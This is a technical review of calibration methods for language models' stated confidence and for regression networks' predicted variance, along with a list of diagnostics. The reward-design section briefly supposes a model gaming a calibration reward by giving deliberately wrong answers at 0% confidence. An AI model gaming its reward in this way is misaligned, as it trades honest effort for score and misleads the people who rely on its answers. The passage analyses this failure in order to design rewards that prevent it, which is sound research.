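The confidence a model states also depends on the prompt. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models as judges of whether a text is faithful to its source. The paper's own prompts, some of which include a rubric reserving 95 to 100 for absolute certainty, lowered the calibration error and widened the spread of stated confidence on every model. Saturation under a bare prompt is therefore weak evidence about the range of confidence a capable model can express.

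### Which parts of a model write the high number?

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence to particular components of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered factual questions and rated each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and left the rest of the text unchanged. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers over low ones just before it wrote its rating, and identified which internal activations accounted for the difference.

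They ran this search only on cases in which the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. The responsible components were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, nearly all of them were feed-forward blocks in the last third of the network, and eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions also appeared for the other two. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

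To correct the ratings, Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's activations for its wrong answers and for the correct replacements. They then subtracted α times this difference from the activations of ten components while the model wrote its rating. The table shows the result for Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Strength α | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
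| 0 (no change) | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |

Strengthening the correction from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the ECE but worsened the Brier score. The model had already given its answers, so its accuracy was the same in every row, and the Brier score can only have risen because the ratings separated right from wrong answers less well. The stronger correction brought the average rating closer to the accuracy by reducing the differences between ratings. Steering helped less on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where the best setting lowered the ECE by about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

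In further substitutions, the components responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own message. Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may make high confidence the default, but they examined only instruction-tuned models and so could not test this.

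### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers and leaves the stated confidence untrained. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for miscalibration and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

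z − (c − z)².

For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². This increases with p, so a better answer still gets a higher reward. Without the first term, z, the model could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

This works only if the penalty is bounded. Suppose we replace the squared error with the log loss. The table compares the expected rewards when the stated confidence is honest.

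| Chance of being right, p | Squared penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log penalty, any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success scores lower than a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

The squared penalty has the milder side effect of weakening the incentive to improve on questions where the model's confidence is low. At confidence c, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one. At 10% confidence the difference is 0.2, compared with 1 under the plain correctness reward.

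Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The last column shows the average over six sets of questions unlike those in training.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE, other tasks |
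|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same model, token probability of its answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The scores in the second row are what a model would get by stating 100% confidence on every question. The token probabilities of the model in that row were just as overconfident on average, but they still separated right answers from wrong ones well. RLCR restored most of this separation in the stated confidence and also corrected the overconfidence, but accuracy fell by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks, much of the miscalibration remained.

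Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward multiplied out. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The model's Brier score of 0.166 was well below the 0.230 it would have scored by stating the same confidence every time, so it had learned to do more than lower its confidence overall. Before training, the activations at the confidence token favoured high digits for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they favoured low digits for many of the wrong answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had.

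They also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Under this reward, writing the marker raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. A marker can show where the reasoning became doubtful, but it doesn't separate a 10% chance of success from a 50% one.

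Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration produce conflicting gradients during joint training. Their method, DCPO, gives the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separate rewards and masks the gradients so that each reward trains only its own tokens. This resembles faithful regression, which stops the variance gradient from reaching the layers shared with the mean. The RLCR theorem does not rule out such a conflict, because it concerns the best possible policy, not the training process.

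### Why a good reward may not be enough

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per question from three models on a large set of mathematics problems. All three models mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers showed the same concentration.

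Suppose the model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values, giving value i the probability π_i through a softmax over logits η_i. Let u_i be the expected calibration reward for stating value i, and J the average reward over all the values. Then

∂J/∂η_i = π_i (u_i − J).

The update to each value is proportional to how often the model already states it. If one value has probability 1 − ε, the absolute gradients over all logits add up to at most 2ε, which is 0.02 for a probability of 0.99.

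Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and can state only 0.95 or 0.30 as its confidence. If it states 0.30 1% of the time, the gradient on the logit for 0.30 is 0.004. If it stated both values equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, or 25 times larger. Under gradient flow, the probability of stating 0.30 takes about 128 units of time to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, but only about 16 to rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

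So the bottleneck slows learning but doesn't prevent it. GRPO, the algorithm used here, can also enlarge the update when a rare value appears, because it rescales the rewards within each group. But a value with probability 0.01 appears in only 7.7% of groups of eight responses.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. During training the ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. It was slightly underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident by 23 points on MinervaMath. On average across the mathematics tests, the model gave one of its three most common confidence values in 68% of its responses.

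They conclude that the model shifts probability among a few values without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own test results don't support so strong a claim. The average AUROC over eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 71.9% before any training to 82.4% after RLCR. The training procedure may explain the mismatch, because it dropped every question on which all eight responses were right or all were wrong. If the training curves cover only the remaining questions, they leave out the easiest comparisons, which are between questions the model always solves and questions it never solves.

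### Teaching the full range first

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which makes low and middling confidence values common enough to explore.

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and record the share q that are right.
2. Replace the confidence in each response with the target ½q + ½z, where z is 1 if that response is right and 0 if it is wrong.
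3. Draw the same number of responses for every target value.
4. Fine-tune the model on the confidence in all these responses, but on the reasoning and the answer only where the response is right.

For a question that the model solves 30% of the time, right responses get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15. The average target is 0.30, so the targets are calibrated and also separate right responses from wrong ones. The third step is necessary because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1, but it distorts the calibration. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that the model solves about 94% of the time, the ECE rose from 3.4% to 30.6% after fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning with RLCR then reduced it to 2.8%.

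The table gives ECE and AUROC in percent for five reinforcement learning methods, each without and with the extra stage. The unfamiliar tasks are eight sets of general questions not used in training.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14.5 → 8.6 | 82.4 → 86.3 | 31.2 → 18.2 | 69.4 → 71.3 |
| DCPO | 12.2 → 10.4 | 78.2 → 85.1 | 32.4 → 17.3 | 68.1 → 72.8 |
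| CoCA | 20.0 → 18.5 | 80.7 → 85.6 | 24.1 → 18.9 | 66.8 → 71.2 |
| C3RL | 28.1 → 14.4 | 68.4 → 79.7 | 48.0 → 17.4 | 62.2 → 63.0 |
| ReDoubt | 16.9 → 14.3 | 81.1 → 87.0 | 24.0 → 18.9 | 69.9 → 73.9 |

Every average improved, and accuracy did not fall. The ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark, most clearly where the model had been very overconfident. An application that answers only when it can guarantee at most 10% errors could answer 63% of the mathematics questions with CalibSFT followed by RLCR, compared with 31% with RLCR alone. The extra stage took more GPU-hours than RLCR itself, which took 127. Fine-tuning took 9, but generating the 50 responses per question took 147.

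It is less clear whether a broad range of values causes the improvement. When Wang and colleagues skipped the balancing in the third step, the fine-tuned model put 92% of its responses on three values, yet it had a better AUROC than with balancing (81.7% against 79.9%) and a slightly better Brier score. A model can therefore rank its answers well with very few values. The comparison does not cover the later reinforcement learning stage, where the broader range is supposed to help most.

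Four of the five methods train the answer and the confidence together. ReDoubt trains the answers first and then the confidence, much as one can fit a variance after the mean. Without CalibSFT, RLCR was slightly better calibrated on mathematics and ReDoubt was clearly better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, with nearly equal accuracy. But ReDoubt also uses a clipped log score instead of the squared error, so the order of training may not explain the difference. (The log score is less dangerous in a second stage, because the model is no longer learning which answers to give.) DCPO, which trains both together but separates their gradients, had a lower ECE but also a lower AUROC than RLCR on mathematics, and was no better on unfamiliar tasks. These results don't establish that joint training is the main problem.

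### Learning confidence from repeated answers

A more direct approach is to fine-tune the model on its own success rate, without reinforcement learning. In *Distilling Self-Consistency*, Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, but it requires an answer key because it counts correct answers rather than matching ones.

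The pre-registered version kept only the 1,107 questions that the model's most frequent answer got right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This version failed. AUROC on new questions dropped from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, and the share of answers at the ceiling rose slightly, from 97.7% to 98.4%. Almost all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model could fit them by always stating 95%.

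An exploratory second run used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. The model trained on unshuffled targets stated either 5% or 95% confidence for almost every answer, in nearly equal numbers. It was right on 22% of the answers given 5% and 77% of those given 95%, so its stated confidence was useful for detecting errors but still poorly calibrated at both ends. Accuracy was again lower than before. The result comes from one model and one random seed, and was found after the planned analysis had failed.

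### How far the analogy with variance collapse goes

In both confidence saturation and variance collapse, the reported uncertainty becomes far too small, but some information about the ranking of errors survives. Jordahn and colleagues found that collapsed variances were often still in roughly the right order, so multiplying them by one constant repaired much of the damage. A saturated model states the same confidence for most of its answers, so rescaling can turn every 95% into 70% but can't rank those answers. The information needed to rank them has to come from the token probabilities, the internal activations, repeated sampling or further training.

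The causes differ more, so although "collapse" describes the symptom of both failures, it suggests the wrong remedy. Training itself causes variance collapse, because the Gaussian NLL has no lower bound. Stated confidence is saturated before any training on confidence begins, and the RLCR reward is bounded and penalises saturation. This reward can still fail to correct the saturation, because the model rarely samples low values and the updates weaken as the confidence becomes more concentrated. The components that Zhao and colleagues found suggest a learned way of expressing confidence that depends little on whether the answer is right.

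Training on questions that the model has already learned to answer might still cause both failures. The best confidence under the RLCR reward is the success rate on the training questions, just as the best variance under the NLL is the squared training residual. Suppose a model trains on a small set of questions until it gets 95% of them right, but gets only 60% of new ones right. If it cannot tell the two kinds apart, it learns from the reward to state 95% confidence on both. On new questions, this adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to the Brier score.

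This is an inference, because none of these experiments varied accuracy on the training questions alone. The failed run on Gemma comes closest, since the model already answered most of its training questions correctly. But the model's confidence started at its maximum, so the run shows only that such data do not lower it. The HotpotQA result shows no sign of the effect, with an ECE of 0.03 on new questions of the same kind, although 20,000 training questions may be too many to memorise. The filter that Wang and colleagues used should also weaken the effect, because it removes questions that the model always gets right. A direct test would train a model to answer a small set of questions until its accuracy is nearly perfect, then train one copy's confidence on the same questions and another's on new ones, and compare the two copies on a third set.

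## Which diagnostics reveal each failure?

Training NLL cannot reveal variance collapse, because it improves as the variance collapses. A very low value is not suspicious in itself, since the NLL also depends on the target's units. For example, recording prices in thousands of kroner instead of kroner lowers it by log 1,000, or about 6.9.

The tests that work need held-out data. Anyone who rescales the variances needs another held-out set for testing, because rescaling makes the average squared standardised residual, z², exactly 1 on the data used to fit the scaling constant.

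### Standardised residuals and the smallest σ

The cheapest check compares the average z² on training and hold-out data. On training data it should be near 1 even in a collapsed network. Suppose the network can shift all its log-variances by the same amount, as it can through an unpenalised bias in an exponential output. The slope of the average NLL with respect to that shift is

½(1 − average z²),

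so training can settle only where the average z² is 1, whether the typical residual is 1 or 0.001. While the residuals are still shrinking, the variance lags behind them and the average falls below 1.

The average z², the squared residual divided by the predicted variance, reveals overconfidence when computed on held-out data. If the predicted variance is 0.01 everywhere and the squared residuals average 0.01 on training data and 2 on held-out data, the average z² is 1 on training data and 200 on held-out data. The predicted standard deviations are too small for the held-out data by a factor of about 14. When the variance is inflated, both averages are close to 1 because the large variance matches the large errors.

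A few outliers can also raise the average z² on held-out data, so it helps to check the median of |z|, which is 0.67 for Gaussian errors with the right σ. An average z² of 5 with a median |z| near 0.67 suggests a few extreme errors, whereas collapse raises both the average and the median.

An older check compares the average predicted variance with the mean squared error. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, prefers z-scores (error divided by predicted σ) because they pair each error with its own uncertainty. Suppose half the cases have noise σ = 1 and half have σ = 3, and the network predicts 3 for the first half and 1 for the second. The average predicted variance and the mean squared error are both 5, so the network passes the older check. But the average z² is ½(1/9 + 9), or about 4.6, when it should be 1.

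The smallest predicted σ can give an early warning of collapse during training. With an exponential output, log σ falls linearly once the residuals have vanished. A single exactly fitted point can drive the minimum down, so it helps to record the fifth percentile of σ too. Sometimes the measurement process sets a lower limit on σ. For example, a sensor that rounds to whole units adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so a predicted σ of 0.01 for its readings cannot be right. Without such a limit, one can compare σ with the held-out errors, since a tiny σ is correct for noise-free data if the mean is equally accurate.

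The smallest σ looks normal even when σ is inflated elsewhere. In the sine-wave experiment, the smallest σ would settle near the noise level of 0.01 in the well-fitted part, while σ stays near 0.28 where the prediction is flat, so the largest values are worth recording too.

### Two baselines

A learned variance should at least beat a constant. With the mean held fixed, the best constant variance is the mean squared error on hold-out data, and its NLL there is

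½ log(mean squared error) + ½.

Stirn and colleagues fixed the variance at 1 in their tests, which was too crude for this purpose, but their root-mean-square errors are enough to calculate how the mean-only network would have scored with a fitted constant variance. The values in the table include the term ½ log 2π, as their figures do.

| Data set | Fitted constant | Plain NLL training | Faithful |
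|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.23 | 2.04 | 17.4 |
| Concrete | 0.09 | 2.24 | 2.81 |
| Protein | −4.55 | −3.73 | −4.68 |
| Superconductivity | 0.30 | 10 | 0.29 |
| White wine | 1.17 | 22.6 | 1.20 |
| Yacht | −2.37 | 0.77 | −1.33 |

The faithful network has the same mean as the constant baseline, so the difference between those two columns comes from the variance alone. The learned variance is clearly better only on Protein. The constant variance has a slight advantage because it is fitted to the same errors it is scored on, but with only one parameter fitted, that advantage is far too small to explain the gaps on Boston, Concrete and Yacht.

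If the learned variance performs worse than the constant but outperforms it after rescaling, its scale was wrong, which points to collapse. If it still performs worse after rescaling, it probably also ranks inputs by uncertainty incorrectly.

The second baseline is a mean-only network, with the same architecture minus the variance output, trained with squared error. Comparing against it is the most direct test for inflation. Stirn and colleagues gave both networks the same starting weights and ten-fold split, collected a held-out prediction for every data point, and applied a one-sided paired t-test to the squared errors. Both networks tend to make large errors on the same difficult points, and pairing removes that shared difficulty by subtracting one error from the other.

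Inflation and early stopping on validation NLL can both make the mean less accurate. Inflation is the likelier explanation if the extra error is concentrated where σ is large and persists after longer training.

### Coverage and the probability integral transform

Interval coverage is worth checking at several levels, for example 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. Collapse makes it too low at every level. The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks all levels at once. It is the predicted probability of a value at or below the one observed, u = F(y), where F is the predicted cumulative distribution. For a Gaussian prediction, as *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) gives it,

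u = Φ((y − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution. A target exactly at the predicted mean has u = 0.5, and one 1.96 standard deviations above it has u = 0.975. If the predicted distributions are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a histogram with ten bins has about 10% of them in each.

When the predicted standard deviations are too small, too many targets fall in the tails of the predictions and the histogram becomes U-shaped, while standard deviations that are too large produce a hump in the middle. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) illustrates both shapes with Gaussian predictions whose σ is 3/4, 1 or 5/4 of the correct value.

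| Predicted σ | Two outermost bins | Two middle bins |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too small | 90% | 2% |
| Half the right value | 52% | 10% |
| Right | 20% | 20% |
| Twice the right value | 1% | 39% |

A biased mean usually makes the histogram triangular, according to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022). The same paper warns against relying on formal tests of uniformity, which penalise slight deviations too strictly and may assume that errors are independent when they are correlated.

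When the variance is inflated, the histogram can be misleading. For example, a network might predict a flat line with σ = 0.28 for the sine wave with amplitude 0.4. The average z² is 1 and the 95% intervals contain every target. But much of a sine wave lies near its peaks and troughs, so the two outermost bins hold 28% of the values and the two middle bins only 11%. This pattern looks like variances that are slightly too small, but increasing them would make the predictions worse.

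A network with an inaccurate mean can also produce an even histogram. Stirn and colleagues measured calibration by summing the squared differences between the observed and expected shares in PIT bins. On Naval, the network trained jointly with plain NLL scored 0.004, and the mean-only network with its variance fixed at 1 scored 0.401. The jointly trained network was nearly a hundred times better by this measure, although its mean was over twenty times less accurate.

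### Errors in bins of predicted σ

The next plot shows whether σ is right both where it is small and where it is large. We sort the hold-out cases by predicted σ, divide them into bins of equal size, and plot each bin's root-mean-square error against the square root of its average predicted variance. If the variances are right, the points lie on the diagonal.

When σ collapses, a plot of observed error against predicted σ, binned by σ, shows errors far above the diagonal. If σ still ranks the errors correctly, they rise from bin to bin, and multiplying σ by a constant brings them back to the diagonal. If the ranking is lost, the errors are about the same in every bin, and if it is reversed, they fall as σ rises. An inflated network's errors can lie exactly on the diagonal, because its σ describes them correctly.

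The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which Levi and colleagues introduced, reduces the plot to a single number. It divides the absolute gap in each bin by the predicted value and averages the results over bins. ENCE is convenient for comparing models, but unlike the plot, it does not show the direction of the error.

### Discarding the most uncertain predictions

The last regression test checks only whether σ ranks the predictions correctly by error. Jordahn and colleagues used it on collapsed networks, discarding the most uncertain predictions first and plotting the average error of the rest. The curve falls if the ranking is right, stays flat if σ carries no information about the errors, and rises if the ranking is reversed. They also plotted an "oracle" curve by discarding the predictions with the largest actual errors first.

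No σ can be expected to match the oracle when the noise is random. If half the cases have σ = 1 and half have σ = 3, the average absolute error is 1.60. A perfect σ can at best reduce this to 0.80, by discarding the noisier half. The oracle reduces it to 0.50 by discarding the half with the largest actual errors.

Multiplying every variance by a constant leaves the curve unchanged, so a collapsed network can pass. An inflated network often passes easily, since its σ is large where its mean is bad. The curve may also fall for a trivial reason. In the molecular networks, both the prediction and the variance were sums over atoms, so large molecules might simply have had larger variances and errors. Jordahn and colleagues plotted variance and error against the number of atoms and found that size alone did not explain the ranking.

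### Networks that pass the wrong tests

Suppose five networks make the same errors on held-out data and differ only in the σ they predict. Half of the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half have a standard deviation of 3. The last column shows the average absolute error after discarding the half of the predictions with the largest σ.

| Network | σ for each half | Average z² | 95% coverage | NLL | Error after discarding |
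|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1, 3 | 1 | 95% | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Collapsed | 0.1, 0.3 | 100 | 15.5% | 48.2 | 0.80 |
| Constant | √5, √5 | 1 | 92.8% | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Reversed, then rescaled | 6.4, 2.1 | 1 | 91.8% | 1.81 | 2.39 |
| Inflated | 1, 3 | 1 | 95% | 1.05 | 0.80 |

The constant network predicts σ = √5 everywhere, which matches the average variance, (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Its average z² is 0.2 in the calm half and 1.8 in the volatile half, so the overall average is 1, as expected from a calibrated model. Its nominal 95% intervals extend 4.38 to either side of the mean and contain nearly 100% of the targets in the calm half and about 86% in the volatile half. With 200 test points, chance alone moves coverage by about 1.5 percentage points, so overall coverage of 92.8% would hardly raise suspicion.

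Binning by predicted σ doesn't help here, because every case has the same σ and each bin is a random mixture. The PIT histogram has a hump, with 29% of the values in the two middle bins, but doesn't show which inputs are responsible. Finding them requires grouping the cases by input, for example by district, or training a small model to predict the squared hold-out residuals from the inputs. In this example the model would predict average squared residuals of 1 and 9. Pernot calls calibration at each level of predicted uncertainty "consistency" and calibration across the inputs "adaptivity".

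The inflated network is harder to detect. Suppose the true noise is 1 everywhere, and the large errors in the second half come mostly from structure that the network failed to learn. If those errors look Gaussian, every number in its row equals that of the correct network. A mean-only network that learned the structure would have a root-mean-square error of 1 instead of 2.24 and, with a fitted constant variance, an NLL of 0.50 instead of 1.05. No test of σ against the network's own errors can detect this failure, so the comparison with a mean-only network is necessary even when the uncertainty looks good.

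### How far to trust calibration metrics

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, compared 13 metrics by scoring ensembles trained on 16 real and 10 synthetic data sets. The metrics included accuracy and sharpness (how narrow the predictions are). Proper scoring rules mostly agreed with one another, as did metrics based on bins or coverage levels. But the two groups often disagreed, and on the real data their rankings of the data sets were partly reversed. When the researchers recalibrated the ensembles, at least one metric improved and another got worse in almost every case. An improvement in one reported metric is therefore weak evidence that a correction worked.

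To find out which metrics to trust, they also simulated perfectly calibrated predictions and deliberately distorted them. Shrinking every σ by 10% barely changed the NLL, as the formula implies, since the expected NLL rises by only 0.012. It rises by 47 when σ is ten times too small, so the NLL's insensitivity to small miscalibration is no reason to distrust it as a test for collapse.

Another of their results is less convincing. They multiplied the predicted means by 0.9 and counted it as a mistake when a scoring rule improved. But they had created each prediction by adding noise e to the true target y, so the new error is 0.9e − 0.1y. Its mean square, 0.81σ² + 0.01y², is smaller than σ² when |y| is below about 4.4σ. The predictions at those points had become more accurate on average, so a rule that rewards accuracy should improve.

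Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE, although it tended to rank the models in the opposite order from most other metrics on the noise-free synthetic data. They also think highly of the coverage width-based criterion, which detected their artificial errors most reliably. This criterion multiplies the average interval width by a steep penalty for insufficient coverage, so an interval of exactly zero width gets a perfect score of zero, which is a drawback in a test for collapse.

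Binned metrics depend on the number of cases in each bin. Pernot showed that for calibrated data, ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins. With k Gaussian errors per bin, chance alone produces an ENCE of about 1/√(πk), which is 5.6% when k is 100 and 12.6% when k is 20. In Pernot's simulation, 5,000 perfectly calibrated predictions in 36 bins had an ENCE of 5%. Two ENCE values are therefore comparable only if they use the same binning.

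*Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) adds that ENCE has no built-in threshold for passing. Pernot therefore calculates ENCE for several numbers of bins, fits a straight line to it against the square root of the number of bins, and extends the line to zero bins. If the data are calibrated, the confidence interval for the intercept should include zero. For 13,885 molecular energies whose published ENCE was about 5%, the intercept was 1.9%, small but significantly above zero. A few extreme errors distorted the ENCE when there were few bins, while a similar measure based on z-scores was stable.

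Wibbeke and colleagues suggest at least 500 to 1,000 test cases and about 100 per bin, though they call the per-bin figure an educated guess. With fewer cases, the average z² and the NLL against a constant are safer because they don't need bins.

Researchers also disagree about what calibration should mean. Levi and colleagues concluded that the usual definition is uninformative because their randomly drawn standard deviations could pass a coverage test. *CRUDE* (2020) replies that this conclusion confuses calibration with sharpness, and that a calibrated forecast need not be sharp. That is right about the terms, but coverage alone still cannot show that σ is useful for any particular case. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) likewise calls calibration necessary but not sufficient, and recommends supplementing it with proper scoring rules.

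### Stated confidence in language models

For language models, the first diagnostic is a histogram of stated confidence values, drawn separately for right and wrong answers. Cacioli uses a screen that rejects a confidence signal if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the values fall on the same side of 50%. All seven small models failed the screen, and the verdicts were the same when Cacioli split the questions randomly in half.

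The 50% line is a crude criterion, so the screen is best used as a reason to look closer. A model with 60% confidence in its doubtful answers and 95% in its safe ones fails the screen, even if those values are exactly right. Confidence estimates can also be useful when they take few distinct values. The fine-tuned Gemma model ranked its answers fairly well with little more than 5% and 95%.

Answers without a readable confidence also need to be counted. In Cacioli's data, the confidence was unreadable for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones, so dropping these answers lowers the measured accuracy.

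The entropy of the confidence tokens, −Σ p log p over the possible values, measures how much the stated confidence would vary if the model answered again. If a value is written in several tokens, p is the probability of the whole number. Entropy is 0.06 when two values have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.67 when they have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Wang and colleagues found that the number of distinct values sampled per question closely followed this entropy during reinforcement learning, and that both stayed low. Low entropy at the start is therefore a warning sign that the model will rarely sample other values during training.

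Outside training, low entropy is not a fault. A model might always state 95% on 60% of the questions and always state 70% on the rest. Its entropy is zero on each question, but the pooled values have an entropy of 0.67, all of which comes from differences between questions. Another model might choose at random on every question, stating 95% with probability 0.6 and 70% with probability 0.4. Its pooled histogram looks the same, but its entropy is also 0.67 on each question, and the stated value is uninformative. Comparing the entropy of the pooled values with the average entropy per question distinguishes the two models.

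### Calibration error and discrimination together

ECE is not very informative without AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, say 70%, has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one.

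A falling ECE with a flat AUROC means that the model has adjusted its average confidence, but its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones no better than before. An AUROC above 0.5 can also mislead, because it can come entirely from a few answers with confidence below the ceiling, as it did for Cacioli's small models. An application cannot reject the least certain 20% of answers if 97% of all answers have the same confidence.

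Like ENCE, ECE is above zero by chance in any finite sample. With 100 answers in each bin and accuracy near 70%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04.

Calculating ECE over mixed tasks can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer, and gets 90% of an easy set and 50% of an equally large hard set right. The pooled ECE is zero, but the confidence is 20 percentage points too low on the easy set and 20 points too high on the hard set, which is the same failure as predicting √5 everywhere.

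Plotting average confidence against accuracy, with one point per task, shows whether confidence follows difficulty across tasks. If it does, the ratio of the change in confidence to the change in accuracy is near 1. For the model that Wang and colleagues trained, confidence fell only a quarter as much as accuracy between an easier and a harder mathematics test. The ratio doesn't measure how well confidence distinguishes between questions within a task, so one still needs the AUROC on each task separately.

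### Is the information missing or only unstated?

If a model's stated confidence ranks its answers badly, its token probabilities may still rank them better. To check, developers can calculate the AUROC of the token probabilities on the same answers. If it is clearly higher than the AUROC of the stated confidence, the model has information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, and developers can use the token probabilities directly or train the model to state them.

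Regressing stated confidence on token probabilities is less useful. When Cacioli tried this, the share of variance explained on held-out questions had a median of 0.06 and a mean of −0.60. A single model with almost constant confidence dominated the mean. When stated confidence barely varies, there is little variance to explain, so a low result can occur whether or not the token probabilities are informative.

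After a chain of reasoning, the token that states the answer often has a probability near 1 whatever the model concluded, so repeated sampling is a better check on the model's stated confidence. This involves asking the same question several times, perhaps ten, at a temperature above zero, grouping the answers by meaning, and recording the share that agree with the answer under test. If a model states 95% confidence but only six of ten answers agree, its stated confidence doesn't reflect the uncertainty visible in its answers. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points per question.

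Agreement cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement all have an AUROC near 0.5, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations and labelled answers can show whether any usable signal remains.

### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Average z² near 1 on training data, far above 1 on hold-out data | Variance collapse | Median of \|z\|, then discard the most uncertain predictions |
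| High average z², but median \|z\| near 0.67 | A few extreme errors | Inspect the cases with the largest \|z\| |
| Smallest σ keeps falling or is below the known measurement error | Collapse under way | Hold-out z² at successive points in training |
| Good z² and coverage, but a less accurate mean than a mean-only network | Variance inflation, or training stopped too early | Train longer, then plot residuals against inputs where σ is large |
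| Hold-out NLL worse than a constant variance, even after rescaling | Lost or reversed ranking | Errors in bins of predicted σ |
| Error stays flat as uncertain predictions are discarded | Noise is constant, or σ misses its variation | Predict squared hold-out residuals from the inputs |
| Correct coverage overall, wrong coverage within groups | σ ignores a relevant input | Average z² for each group |
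| PIT histogram slopes to one side | Biased mean | Average residual for each group |
| Nearly all stated confidences share a few high values | Confidence saturation | AUROC of token probabilities and of agreement |
| ECE near zero, AUROC near 0.5 | Constant confidence that matches average accuracy | Confidence against accuracy for each task |
| Confidence barely changes between easy and hard tasks | Stated confidence does not follow difficulty | Agreement between repeated answers on both tasks |
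| Answer token nearly certain, but repeated answers disagree | Uncertainty lies in the choice of reasoning | AUROC of agreement |
| Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement all near chance | Consistent mistakes, or no usable signal | Classifier on internal activations |
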